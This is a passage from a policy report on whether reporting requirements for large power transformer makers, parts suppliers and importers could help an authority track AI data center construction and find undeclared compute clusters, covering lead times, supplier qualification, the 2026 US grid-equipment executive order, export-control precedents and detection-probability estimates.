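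References, meaning similar units already in service with other buyers, can take the longest to acquire. Astor took nine years to work up from a 100 MVA unit to a 675 MVA one. A firm that entered during a shortage might move faster, because more buyers would risk ordering from it.

| Step | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant and test hall | 2.5 to 3 years | Charlotte and Gallman projects |
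| Training workers | Several years to reach full output | RMI |
| Type and short-circuit tests | No published average | — |
| Winning references | 3 years from 154 kV to 400 kV | Astor |
| Qualification | 45 to 180 days | U.S. International Trade Commission |
| Design, production and delivery | A year or more, plus any wait for a slot | U.S. International Trade Commission, CG Power |

Construction, qualification and a year of production take 3.6 to 4.5 years in total, assuming the first buyer asks for no references and the new plant has no queue. For a maker that already has a plant and references, such as CG Power, only the last two rows of the table apply.

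An authority would have years of notice before a new firm could deliver, since a transformer factory is hard to hide. But it might not learn that a foreign buyer had approved an existing maker, because buyers keep their lists of approved suppliers private.

### How much qualification holds back new makers

Most US buyers require suppliers to qualify before bidding. Seven of nine US producers and 10 of 12 importers told the U.S. International Trade Commission that they usually or always had to do so, and 14 of 16 buyers said the same of their suppliers. Three buyers reported that a supplier had failed to qualify or had lost its approval since 2018.

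Buyers can approve individual factories as well as companies. One US buyer added Hyosung's Memphis plant to its approved list, while another dropped Mitsubishi's plants in Tennessee and Japan because they were not meeting its specifications. A new plant owned by an established group may therefore have to qualify, although it can offer its parent's designs and record.

Long-term contracts add further delay. Seven of nine US producers said buyers usually or always required a blanket agreement, which sets the terms for future orders, before a maker could bid on a project. Comparable agreements between utilities and makers typically last two to five years, so a maker that misses one round may have to wait for the next. RMI also reports that utilities' preference for familiar suppliers can make it hard for new manufacturers to get certified, and suggests that the US Department of Energy introduce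 utilities to foreign makers with spare capacity.

Still, eight of the 17 buyers that answered the commission had changed suppliers since 2018, and several had approved new ones because of rising demand. The new suppliers included Iljin, LS Electric and Royal SMIT, all of which already made transformers elsewhere. The evidence suggests that qualification delays an experienced maker by a few months and is a much greater obstacle to an inexperienced one.

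Bidding also spreads information about an order. Most US buyers contact three to eight suppliers before each purchase. An authority that collected inquiries as well as orders could learn of a project from a maker that lost the bid.

### Whether data center developers accept new makers sooner

The IEA found in February 2025 that industrial buyers have more flexible rules and shorter contracts than grid operators do. This is weak evidence that data center developers will accept new makers sooner, because the comparison does not cover qualification and the IEA says industrial buyers typically order smaller, lower-voltage equipment. The 230 kV transformers for a 1,000 MW campus are more like a grid operator's purchase.

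Recent orders are better evidence. Data centers have been more willing than US utilities to buy large Chinese transformers. But Wood Mackenzie traces the utilities' caution to an earlier US ban on Chinese grid equipment, so the difference may reflect political risk more than attitudes to unfamiliar makers. CG Power's first order for the global data center market is a clearer example, but the company was far from new. Neither example shows a data center developer trusting a maker that is new to large transformers.

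A developer has good reasons to be less strict than a utility about which makers it buys from. Its expensive chips earn nothing while it waits for transformers, and a campus with a spare unit can keep running if one fails. But if the local utility will own or operate the substation, the utility's approved list may still apply. Developers probably have more freedom when they buy through contractors. Engineering and construction firms took 34 percent of US imports of large power transformers in 2023, compared with less than 10 percent of US makers' domestic shipments.

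Skipping qualification would save a developer only a modest amount of time, since it takes at most 180 days in the commission's survey. The option to skip it matters more for an owner who wants to hide a cluster. Such an owner could accept a higher risk of failure and order from any maker able to build the units, so utilities' caution would do little to steer undeclared clusters toward familiar makers.

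US policy may soon narrow the choice for both kinds of buyer. The Department of Energy has until December 24, 2026, to publish rules under the August executive order on foreign grid equipment, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Wood Mackenzie says it is unclear how the order will apply to equipment that serves data centers.

### Why an approved maker may have no slot to sell

Waits for large transformers remain long. The U.S. International Trade Commission reported that they averaged 3.0 years for US-made units and 1.5 years for imports in 2023. Wood Mackenzie put the mid-2025 average at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. A campus with its own power plant might need both kinds.

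More recent figures are higher, but they are maximums, so they do not show that the average wait has grown since 2025. In January 2026, Hitachi Energy's chief executive told S&P Global that customers were waiting up to 40 months for large units. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that analysts at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, estimated waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, an undated analysis, describes some improvement in waits for power transformers.

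It is also hard to say how much waits have grown. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that they rose over four years from about six months to more than two years. But the U.S. Department of Energy warned in 2014 that a large power transformer could take more than 20 months if the maker had trouble getting parts or materials. The six-month figure may include smaller transformers.

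An authority that subtracted makers' output from their stated capacity would overestimate what a new buyer could get. US makers reported 14,776 MVA more capacity than output in 2023, nominally enough for almost ten orders of 1,500 MVA. But in the same survey, several makers said they were turning away new customers, and one blamed a lack of production slots, designers and workers.

New plants do not necessarily have room for new customers. Hitachi Energy's chief executive told S&P Global that the company invests only where existing orders or long-term agreements already cover the output. A factory built on those terms could open with few slots for new customers, and would help them only indirectly, by drawing other buyers away from makers with shorter queues.

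Order books are still partly open. US makers told the trade commission that buyers pay only modest fees to reserve slots and that the reservations are not binding. Some slots must therefore open up when projects are delayed or canceled. One US buyer noticed that makers were putting larger orders ahead of smaller ones, which would favor an order for five matching 300 MVA units.

A data center owner can also outbid most utilities. Yury Dvorkin, who studies power systems at Johns Hopkins University, told Tuddenham that transformers will go first "to whoever can pay the highest premium". At the prices in Astor's April 2026 contract, doubling the price of the campus's five transformers would add between $32 million and $52 million, or less than $70 for each of the 770,000 H100s the campus could hold.

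### How a shortage encourages new makers

Wood Mackenzie puts the US shortage of power transformers at 15 percent for 2026. The shortage is worst at 100 MVA and above, the sizes that matter most for a large data center campus.

High prices reward any firm that can enter the market. Power transformer prices rose 77 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to Power Magazine, and Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that makers' profit margins on them quadrupled. Buyers who cannot get a production slot from their usual supplier also have more reason to approve another maker. The shortage therefore speeds up entry, but it also leaves few free slots for a hidden buyer.

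Worldwide capacity has been slow to respond. Demand for transformers above 10 MVA has risen 23 percent since 2019, while capacity has grown by less than 5 percent, according to Rystad Energy's *Transformer procurement strategies evolve to mitigate growing sourcing risks*. If plants were full in 2019, they could now meet about 85 percent of demand:

1.05 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 0.85

This matches Wood Mackenzie's estimate for the United States, but that may be a coincidence. Rystad describes the 2019 market as relatively balanced, but some plants may still have had spare capacity. Christoffersen's count of factories, also from Rystad, implies far more capacity than demand.

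Forecasts disagree about when the shortage will end. Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortfall, counted in units, to shrink by about 85 percent between 2025 and 2030. The Johns Hopkins study that Tuddenham describes puts the shortfall at almost 15 percent of demand over the next four years if demand stays high, rising to about 25 percent if a trade disruption cuts off up to 70 percent of the materials from unstable trading partners. The study finds no shortage if demand grows modestly.

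The forecasts may disagree partly because they differ on what limits production. The Johns Hopkins researchers look closely at materials and expect copper to run short as early as 2027, followed by steel and nickel. If they are right, new factories will add fewer transformers than their stated capacity suggests.

If the shortage eases, buyers will keep the suppliers they approved during it. Plants now under construction in the United States are due to start production between 2027 and 2029. By about 2030, a buyer could have more approved makers to choose from, and those makers could have more open production slots. That combination would be the hardest for an authority to monitor.

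### The parts that new makers buy

New transformer makers usually buy their core steel, tap changers, bushings and pressboard from other companies. If fewer companies make these parts than make transformers, an authority could ask the parts makers for their sales records and learn which transformer makers are busy. This would be especially useful for tracking transformer makers in countries outside the reporting regime.

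| Part | Main makers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Grain-oriented electrical steel | Baowu (China), Nippon Steel and JFE (Japan), POSCO (South Korea), Thyssenkrupp (Germany), Cleveland-Cliffs (United States) | China makes about a third; the United States has one producer |
| Tap changers that work under load | Reinhausen (Germany), Hitachi Energy, Huaming (China) | High; Reinhausen may have half the market or more |
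| Bushings | Hitachi Energy, Trench Group | No public shares |
| Pressboard | Weidmann (Switzerland), Hitachi Energy | No public shares |

Grain-oriented electrical steel looks promising because so few mills make it. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. RMI counts two US suppliers, but it includes makers of the different electrical steel used in motors. Supply is also tight. The IEA reports that the price doubled between 2021 and mid-2023, partly because some mills switched to steel for electric car motors.

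But it is hard to tell from a sale of this steel what kind of transformer it will go into. The steel accounts for more than 20 percent of the cost of a large power transformer, so the campus order might contain $6 million to $10 million worth at Astor's prices. The same amount could go into many small distribution transformers. The steel may also pass through a separate company that cuts and stacks cores, as it does in Mexico, and the mill might then not know which transformer maker had bought it.

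Tap changers are a better candidate. Transformer makers order them for a particular voltage and current, and a three-phase transformer often needs only one, so tap changer sales would give a rough count of large transformers. Reinhausen is the clear market leader. If it has half the market, it alone contributes 50² = 2,500 points to the HHI, enough to make the market highly concentrated.

Unfortunately for an authority, there are Chinese alternatives. MarketPublishers, which sells market research, lists ten major makers of tap changers that work under load, and at least four are Chinese. A buyer could also accept a simpler device that operators can adjust only when the transformer is off, but the campus would then have to control its voltage with other equipment.

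A bushing's rating also indicates the size of the transformer it is made for. Five three-phase units with six bushings each would need 30. *Dual Taps on Transformer Bushings*, a thesis by Rajarajan at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports that bushings cause 15 to 30 percent of transformer failures, so an ordinary buyer would probably be reluctant to accept an unknown brand. An owner that has a spare transformer and wants to keep its data center secret might be less selective.

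Pressboard is harder to judge. A supplier that cuts it to fit a particular design would see the dimensions of the windings and could tell a 300 MVA transformer from a small one, but a supplier that sells plain sheets would learn only the amount sold.

Hitachi Energy appears in three of the four rows because it took over the grid business of ABB, a Swiss-based engineering group. ABB's product page *Transformer insulation and components* offers bushings, tap changers and insulation to transformer makers. An authority could therefore learn something about Hitachi Energy's independent competitors from its order book for parts. Those competitors would probably object to a rule requiring a rival to report their purchases, unless the data went straight to the authority.

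Dependence on outside parts can also slow new makers. Six of the ten US producers told the U.S. International Trade Commission that supplies of materials limited their capacity. One buyer said that five large makers, including Hitachi and Siemens Energy, had deals with their suppliers for better and more stable prices. A new maker without such deals may have to pay more or wait longer, especially in a shortage.

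### What an order for parts would reveal

Trench Group contracted to supply Astor, a Turkish maker, with bushings for data center transformers. Even if Turkey were outside the reporting regime, an authority that monitored parts would have learned from a report of this contract that Astor was preparing for a lot of data center work, though not where any of the data centers were.

The contract would have been hard to match to an order because Trench signed it a month before Astor signed its large US contracts of March 2026. Makers that buy parts in bulk can do so before they know which transformers will use them. If a maker instead waits for an approved design, it will order parts after the customer has ordered the transformer, and by then the authority could already have learned more from the transformer order.

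Parts sales would be more useful as a check on totals. Suppose a maker reported building 150 large transformers in a year but had bought tap changers for 200. Stock and spare parts might explain the other 50, but the authority could ask the maker to account for them. If a maker reported nothing, the authority could roughly estimate its output from tap changer sales. Either way, the authority would still need the maker, the importer or the buyer to identify the site.

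This check would work best for makers that rely on European parts. Reinhausen, Weidmann and Hitachi Energy are all headquartered in Germany or Switzerland, so two governments could supply much of the data. The check would work worst for makers in China, which can buy steel and tap changers at home. Makers elsewhere could also switch to Chinese parts, although they might have to repeat some tests and persuade their customers to accept them. If China stayed outside the regime, reporting by parts makers would therefore leave a gap there, as would reporting by transformer makers.

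## Which suppliers a reporting regime would miss

A reporting regime might capture some of a maker's orders and miss others. Astor's factory is in Turkey, outside US jurisdiction, but US buyers accounted for two-thirds of its unfilled orders in August 2026. The US government could learn about those orders by asking the buyers. The other third included an estimated 38,000 MVA of power transformers, enough for 25 campuses of 1,000 MW. To learn about those, the United States would need Turkey's help or some way to put pressure on Astor.

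### Four legal hooks

A regime can capture an order if a member government has at least one of four legal hooks:

1. The maker is based in a member state.
2. The plant is in a member state.
3. The buyer takes delivery in a member state.
4. The maker depends on a member state for sales, finance or parts.

A country's reporting law can cover foreign plants owned by its own companies. US law, for example, could require GE Vernova, a US company, to report orders at its plants in Turkey, India and Mexico. But the government of the country where a plant is located may object. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. If Germany told Siemens Energy to report orders at its Wuhan plant, the company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

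The second hook avoids that conflict because the request comes from the government of the country where the plant is located. It also works for foreign-owned plants, such as Hyosung's in Memphis.

The third hook puts the duty to report on the importer or buyer, so the maker's nationality doesn't matter. This is the most useful hook against a company that hides a cluster from its own government, but it is useless if a government outside the regime builds a cluster at home with locally made transformers.

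The fourth hook lets a government penalize a maker for refusing to cooperate, even though it has no direct authority over the maker. Mexico agreed in 2020 to track exports of transformer cores because it wanted to avoid US tariffs. In a tougher example from the chip industry, the United States has since 2020 required licenses for some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The factories have largely complied because they cannot easily replace that technology.

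The United States has no comparable hold over transformer makers, which can get most of their parts elsewhere. It could threaten to cut a company off from dollar payments, but that would be a drastic response to a missing report. Its main leverage is access to the US market, which matters a great deal to Astor but hardly at all to TARIL.

### What existing records contain

Governments already collect some information about transformer sales, mostly for taxes and trade disputes. A US customs entry lists the importer, the recipient, the manufacturer, the country of origin and the value. The US tariff schedule has a statistical line for liquid-filled transformers above 100 MVA, so the 300 MVA units for the 1,000 MW campus would be counted separately from much smaller ones.

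The main problem with customs records is that they come too late. A customs officer would first see the nine transformers from Astor's April 2026 contract almost three years after the order, perhaps only months before they began carrying power. Customs records also omit transformers that never cross a border.

Stock-exchange notices, such as Hyosung's from September 2026, come earlier but usually omit the buyer's name and the transformers' ratings. Private companies such as Virginia Transformer do not have to publish them.

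The U.S. International Trade Commission's questionnaires are the closest to what an authority would want. For its 2024 review, the commission sent them to 60 possible importers of large power transformers and got usable data from 12. Many of the other 48 may have had nothing to report, because the customs heading starts at 10 MVA and they may have imported only smaller units. The commission still had to contact five companies for each one that supplied usable data, and an authority starting from import records would probably have to do the same.

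US companies have to answer because the commission can issue subpoenas. If foreign makers refuse, the commission can only draw conclusions against them, which is an example of the fourth hook. The commission keeps each company's figures confidential, so an authority monitoring AI would need its own legal right to the data, and it would need new data far more often than every five years.

### The US order on foreign grid equipment

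On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. The declaration is the closest current US law comes to a rule on who may supply large transformers. It is now numbered Executive Order 14421, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), though early legal summaries call it 14420.

*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) prohibits buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-made equipment only if several conditions hold. The deal must have begun after August 26. A "Covered Foreign Entity", or a company under its control or jurisdiction, must have designed, made or supplied the equipment or a critical component. The Secretary of Energy must also have found that the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply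 disruption or other serious harm.

Covered Foreign Entities include countries under a US arms embargo. White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. South Korea, India, Turkey and Mexico are not on the list, but the Secretary can add any country whose conduct harms US security or foreign policy. POWER's *DOE Specifies Foreign Adversaries for Trump BPS Equipment Ban* reports that the Energy Department named only six adversaries for a similar order in 2020: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

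Because the order mentions critical components, it could affect makers in countries that are not on the list. If the department decided that tap changers were critical, a Turkish transformer with a Chinese tap changer might need its approval. But the order defines equipment as foreign-produced only if it was not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States, so a transformer assembled in Memphis around a Chinese core might be exempt. Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* (2026) lists domestic assembly among the questions the order leaves open.

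Besides blocking purchases, the Secretary can license a deal that the order would otherwise prohibit, approve it on conditions, or publish a list of vendors that don't need case-by-case approval. For equipment already in place, the Secretary can order owners to identify, monitor, disconnect or replace it, after considering whether the grid would stay reliable.

None of this takes effect until the department publishes rules and makes specific findings. The rules are due by December 24 and, as of early December, do not appear to have come out. On September 9 the department asked companies for advice on basic questions, including which equipment to cover and how to trace foreign ownership.

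Companies' responses suggest that the rules could still change a lot. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that equipment manufacturers want more clarity, especially about software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to determine. Industry groups support the order's aim but want restrictions to depend on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from, according to Trabish (2026) in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*.

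The rules may also not last. The department issued only one prohibition under the 2020 order, and the Biden administration revoked it.

### Whether the order will reach data centers

The order covers substation transformers in the transmission network, which it defines to include lines of 69 kV or more, and excludes local distribution facilities. The 1,000 MW campus doesn't fit neatly into either category because its transformers connect to a 230 kV line but serve a single customer.

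If the department borrowed its definition from US grid reliability standards, the campus would probably be exempt. Those standards normally count a transformer as part of the bulk electric system only if both its high-voltage and low-voltage sides operate at 100 kV or more. The campus's units step down to 34.5 kV. But the order does not mention this test. The department could also treat substations owned by the local utility differently from those owned by the data center, even if the transformers were identical.

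Data center owners may face restrictions either way. The administration is considering a similar ban on Chinese equipment used in data centers, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. The existing order also lists batteries and some backup power systems, which McGuireWoods describes as particularly important for data centers.

This matters because some US data centers have turned to Chinese makers for large transformers, as Wood Mackenzie reports. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher has seen US imports from China quadruple since 2023, in step with data center demand, according to Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order*. Boucher thinks the order's effect will depend on how strictly the department enforces it, especially on whether data centers must remove transformers they have already installed.

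However, US reliance on China is easy to overstate. SolarQuarter's *US Bulk-Power Equipment Import Restrictions Could Deepen Transformer Supply Shortages* (2026) summarizes Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the order could affect more than $22 billion of imports since the start of 2025, and adds that China supplied almost all US imports of bulk-power equipment in that period. This can only mean almost all imports from the 24 embargoed countries. South Korea alone sold the United States about $700 million of large transformers in 2025, and Boucher also says that the United States has historically not relied much on China for them.

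Most of the $22 billion must be batteries, inverters and other equipment on the order's list rather than transformers, because China's exports of transformers of all sizes to all countries were worth $9.29 billion in 2025.

### What the order could contribute to AI monitoring

The order restricts purchases to protect the grid. It does not require anyone to report an AI data center or explain what a transformer's electricity is for, so any information it gave an AI authority would be a by-product.

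That information could still be useful. A license applicant would presumably have to describe the equipment and identify its maker and buyer. The department is also asking what records owners keep about installed equipment, such as its manufacturer and country of manufacture, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). The emergency law behind the order lets the president demand records and reports about the transactions it covers, and the order delegates that law's powers to the Secretary as far as needed to carry out the order. The department could therefore demand reports on some transformer purchases without a new law, though it would have to justify the demands as protecting the grid.

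But most of these records would cover Chinese equipment delivered in the United States. A rule that required US buyers to report large transformers would capture the same deliveries, as well as those from other countries. Neither the records nor the rule would cover a Chinese transformer shipped to Kazakhstan.

The order could even reduce what the United States can learn. Chinese makers that supply US data centers have some reason to answer questions from the US government, and they would lose that reason if the order shut them out. Buyers in other countries could then take the Chinese makers' production slots, while US data centers would compete for slots at Korean, Turkish and Indian makers.

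State law is unlikely to add much. Texas restricts some electrical equipment from many of the same countries, but its law mainly concerns remote access to the equipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026).

### Suppliers under three possible regimes

In the simplest reporting regime for AI, only the United States would require reports. A second version would add its allies, taken here as the European Union, the rest of NATO, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea. A third would consist of the United States and China.

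Each regime could find out about transformers delivered to its own members by asking the buyers, so the table covers only orders for delivery outside the regime, where a maker's nationality matters most. "Leverage" means that the regime would have to rely on the maker's dependence on the regime's members.

| Suppliers | United States alone | United States and allies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
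| South Korean makers | Leverage | Covered | Leverage |
| Independent Indian makers | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| Independent Turkish makers | Leverage | Covered if Turkey takes part | Leverage |
| GE Vernova and Virginia Transformer in Mexico | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Siemens Energy in Mexico | Leverage | Covered | Leverage |
| IEM and WEG in Mexico | Leverage | Leverage | Leverage |
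| Chinese makers | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Covered |
| Russian makers | Missed | Missed | Mostly missed |

Acting alone, the United States would have considerable leverage over South Korea's two largest makers, because North America accounts for more than half of their order backlogs. It would have much less over Indian makers, though CG Power might cooperate to protect its new US business. A reporting regime would cover the Indian subsidiaries of established groups if the parent company's home country took part.

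Turkey is the ally whose participation is least certain. It belongs to NATO but has not joined Western sanctions on Russia, so it might not require Astor to report orders from Russia or other countries outside the regime.

Export figures give a rough idea of how much each regime would miss. Counting only where the plants are, and using the 2023 export shares, the United States alone would cover 0.4 percent of world exports. For the allied regime, the named countries add up to:

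0.4 (United States) + 27.3 (six EU countries) + 10.0 (South Korea) + 7.1 (Turkey) = 44.8 percent

Without Turkey, the allied regime would cover 37.7 percent. The true figures are somewhat higher because the trade data group some allies, such as Japan and Canada, with other small exporters.

China would be the largest gap under either of these regimes. It supplies 26.1 percent of exports, more than two and a half times the share of South Korea, which would be the next largest gap if the United States acted alone. Under the allied regime, China would account for 47 to 78 percent of uncovered exports, depending on how many of the small exporters are allies.

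The gap is larger for clusters inside China, because Chinese plants sell mostly to domestic buyers. If a data center in China uses a Chinese transformer, the United States and its allies have no supplier they could require to report the sale, except perhaps the maker of an imported part. China's government could see those orders much more easily. One of the country's largest makers, China XD, belongs to a state-owned group.

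An agreement between the United States and China would cover China's exports but miss other suppliers that the allied regime covers. It would cover 26.5 percent of exports and miss 73.5 percent, whereas the allied regime would miss 55.2 percent. The six EU countries alone would have slightly more uncovered exports than China would under the allied regime. A US-China agreement would therefore be a poor substitute for the allied regime, but combining the two would cover at least 70.9 percent of exports.

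The regime would still miss makers in states that belonged to neither group, such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. An owner in one of these countries could buy from a maker there or in another country outside the regime, and no member government would have a direct right to ask about the order.

If China joined, those makers would be easier to pressure, because they could no longer avoid supplier reports by switching from German or Swiss parts suppliers to Chinese ones.

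Russia's large transformer makers include Elektrozavod, Tolyatti Transformer and SVEL. They probably matter little to foreign buyers, because Russia was not among the named exporters in 2023, so it presumably exported less than Slovenia. But they could supply a cluster inside Russia without any transformer imports for another government to notice. Since many Western suppliers have left Russia, these makers may now rely on Chinese parts. If so, China could at least roughly check their output.

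These classifications assume that governments pass on what their makers report. A government building its own undeclared cluster would have a strong reason to withhold those reports. China or the United States could leave a state project out of its reports under the agreement. Reports from a country's own makers are therefore better evidence about private companies than about the government that collects them. The other government would want independent sources, such as foreign-owned plants in that country or foreign makers of tap changers.

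### Export-control groups as a way to bring in new suppliers

Governments have faced a similar problem as more countries learned to make nuclear and military technology. Two groups of countries coordinate their export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear materials and equipment, including dual-use goods.

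Neither group's lists include ordinary grid transformers. The closest items are on the NSG's dual-use list, which covers some high-power direct-current supplies and devices that control the speed of uranium centrifuges. A manufacturer can therefore usually export a 300 MVA transformer without a license, so its government does not learn of the sale through licensing. Sanctions are the main exception. In 2023, for example, the United States extended its license requirement for exports to Russia to cover everything in the customs chapter that includes transformers.

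The groups' membership is more relevant than their lists because it shows which countries already have agencies that license exports and share information with other governments.

| Country | Joined Wassenaar | Joined the NSG |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1996 | 1995 |
| Turkey | 1996 | 2000 |
| Mexico | 2012 | 2012 |
| India | 2017 | Not a member |
| China | Not a member | 2004 |
| Russia | 1996 | 1975 (as the Soviet Union) |
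| Brazil | Not a member | 1996 |

All four countries with growing transformer exports or new plants belong to Wassenaar, and all but India belong to the NSG. Adding transformers to the Wassenaar list would still be difficult because the group decides by consensus, so Russia could block the change. Even if the change passed, China would not be bound by it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better precedent because it has brought in many new suppliers. Seven countries began meeting in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group has since grown to 48 governments. In considering a new member, it takes into account whether the country can supply the goods on its lists. A transformer regime could use the same test and invite a country once it had a plant able to build 300 MVA units.

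A reporting regime would have to add members much faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did, because a transformer plant takes only about three years to build. South Korea joined the NSG 20 years after its first meeting, China after 29 years and Mexico after 37. These delays overstate how long admission has to take, since some of these countries had little to export in the early years.

A buyer can also get around the NSG by using a supplier in a country outside the group. In 2003, authorities seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. An engineering company in Malaysia, which was not an NSG member, had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. The company said it did not know what the parts were for. A transformer maker outside a reporting regime could also be unaware that its product was meant for an AI data center, and this would be more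 plausible because transformers have so many ordinary uses.

The following year, the United Nations Security Council required every country to control exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction, whether or not it belonged to a group like the NSG. A similar requirement for transformer reports would close many of the remaining gaps on paper. But Russia could veto it, and governments would probably be less willing to impose it for ordinary grid equipment.

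India, for example, cooperates with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without being a member. In 2008 the NSG allowed its members to sell India nuclear technology for civilian use. In return, India agreed to accept international inspections at its civilian plants and to follow the group's export guidelines. It applied to join in 2016 but was still not a member in 2025, largely because China objected that India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

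A transformer regime could offer India a similar bargain, with tariff relief in place of nuclear trade. The United States could waive duties on transformers from countries whose makers report their large orders. At the current US rate of 15 percent, the duty on CG Power's $99.2 million order would be about $15 million, and the waiver would be worth more from 2028, when the rate rises to 25 percent. The waiver would do little for TARIL directly, but India's government could require every maker to report to secure it for those that do export.

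## How much monitoring value is lost, and how fast

An authority could use transformer makers' reports to estimate how much data center construction is under way, or to find a single undeclared cluster. Makers outside the reporting regime are a much bigger problem for the second use. The authority can correct its estimate for orders it knows it is missing, but an owner who wants to avoid the regime needs only one maker outside it with room for the order.

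If the expansions at Astor in Turkey and TARIL in India go as planned, they will add 105,000 MVA of annual capacity to the roughly 5 million MVA that Christoffersen's figures imply for the world. If neither company reported its orders and no other maker expanded, the covered share of world capacity would fall by at most 2 percentage points, or 4 points if true world capacity is half that. But the added capacity would be enough each year for 70 orders of 1,500 MVA, the size of the order for the 1,000 MW campus.

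### Estimating total construction

Suppose the makers in a regime receive a share *c* of all data center orders, measured in MVA, and report every one. Their reports add up to *c* times the true total, so the authority can recover the total by dividing:

estimated total = reported orders ÷ c

If 10 percent of supply is uncovered, reports of 90,000 MVA imply a total of 100,000 MVA. The missing 10 percent does little harm as long as the authority knows about it and it stays at 10 percent.

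The estimate goes wrong when coverage changes unnoticed. Suppose a year later buyers order 120,000 MVA, but coverage has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, so makers report only 96,000 MVA. An authority that still divides by 0.9 will estimate about 107,000 MVA, which is 11 percent too low. It will also think orders grew by 7 percent when they grew by 20 percent.

Recent coverage seems to have been steadier than that. The named members of a regime made up of the United States and its allies, including Turkey, would have accounted for 45.0 percent of world exports in 2021 and 44.8 percent in 2023. If the regime had also included China, coverage would have risen from 66.2 to 70.9 percent over the same period, because China and South Korea both gained export share. The data exclude domestic sales and end before the current expansions in India and Turkey, but they show no sign of a rapid loss of coverage.

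The authority would need an independent list of data centers to measure coverage. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles one partly from satellite images. Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Sharper images show the cooling units and their fans, which the group uses to estimate a site's power capacity. If such a list had 50 new campuses and makers had reported orders for 40 of them, the authority would estimate coverage at about 80 percent. With only 50 campuses, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. The list would also tend to leave out hidden sites, whose owners are the most likely to have bought from makers that don't report orders.

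Even a good estimate of the total is too imprecise to reveal one cluster. In a market the size of the US one in 2023, estimating coverage at 90 percent when it was 88 would leave about 3,900 MVA unnoticed, enough for two 1,000 MW campuses.

An estimate of this kind can cover future construction. In its 2024 review, which mostly covered past years, the U.S. International Trade Commission also asked importers how much they had already arranged to import in each quarter of 2024. The total was 132,242 MVA, about 6 percent more than they imported in 2023. An authority that asked the same question about data center orders could estimate construction a year or more in advance.

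### An owner who ignores the regime

Some owners of undeclared clusters may not think about transformer reports at all. A company might fail to register a data center, for example, but buy its electrical equipment in the usual way. If the owner places *k* independent orders, and each has a chance *c* of going to a covered maker, all of them escape with probability (1 − c)^k. The chance that a maker reports at least one is therefore:

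P = 1 − (1 − c)^k

At 80 percent coverage, this gives 80 percent for one order and 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, for five. Here *k* counts separate choices of maker, so five matching transformers from one factory count as a single order.

The next table applies the formula to the possible regimes. It uses each regime's share of 2023 exports as a rough guide to the chance that an owner picks a covered maker. The table includes only transformers delivered outside the regime, since member governments could ask buyers on their own territory.

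| Members | Coverage of exports (%) | Chance of a report, one order (%) | Chance of a report, five orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| United States and China | 26.5 | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| United States and allies | 44.8 | 44.8 | 94.9 |
| United States, allies and China | 70.9 | 70.9 | 99.8 |

A company that builds several campuses is much easier to catch than one that builds just one. With five orders, a moderate loss of coverage makes little difference. If coverage fell from 80 to 60 percent, the chance of at least one report would drop only from 99.97 to 99.0 percent.

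The five-order figures are optimistic because orders are rarely independent. Buyers tend to return to a maker they are happy with, and framework agreements encourage this. At 80 percent coverage, if half of all owners gave all five orders to one maker and the other half chose independently for each order, the average chance of a report would be 90 percent.

The authority also has to recognize that a reported order is for an undeclared data center. If it did so for half of reported orders, effective coverage would fall from 80 percent to 40 percent. The chance of finding the cluster would then be 40 percent with one order and 92 percent with five. Better information about what each transformer is for could therefore help as much as adding more makers to the regime.

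False alarms would be common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW each, enough to need a large power transformer, so the authority would have to rule them out, along with smelters and chip factories.

### An owner who avoids the regime

If an owner deliberately avoids covered makers, whether uncovered makers can fill the order matters much more than the covered makers' share of supply. The campus's 1,500 MVA is about 1.9 percent of what South Korean makers produced in 2023 and less than 0.1 percent of world demand in 2025. A regime that covered 99.9 percent of that demand would still leave out about 2,700 MVA.

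Baker and colleagues make the same point about verification in general. A rational violator chooses the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. They allow for exceptions, such as a weak point that is very expensive to use.

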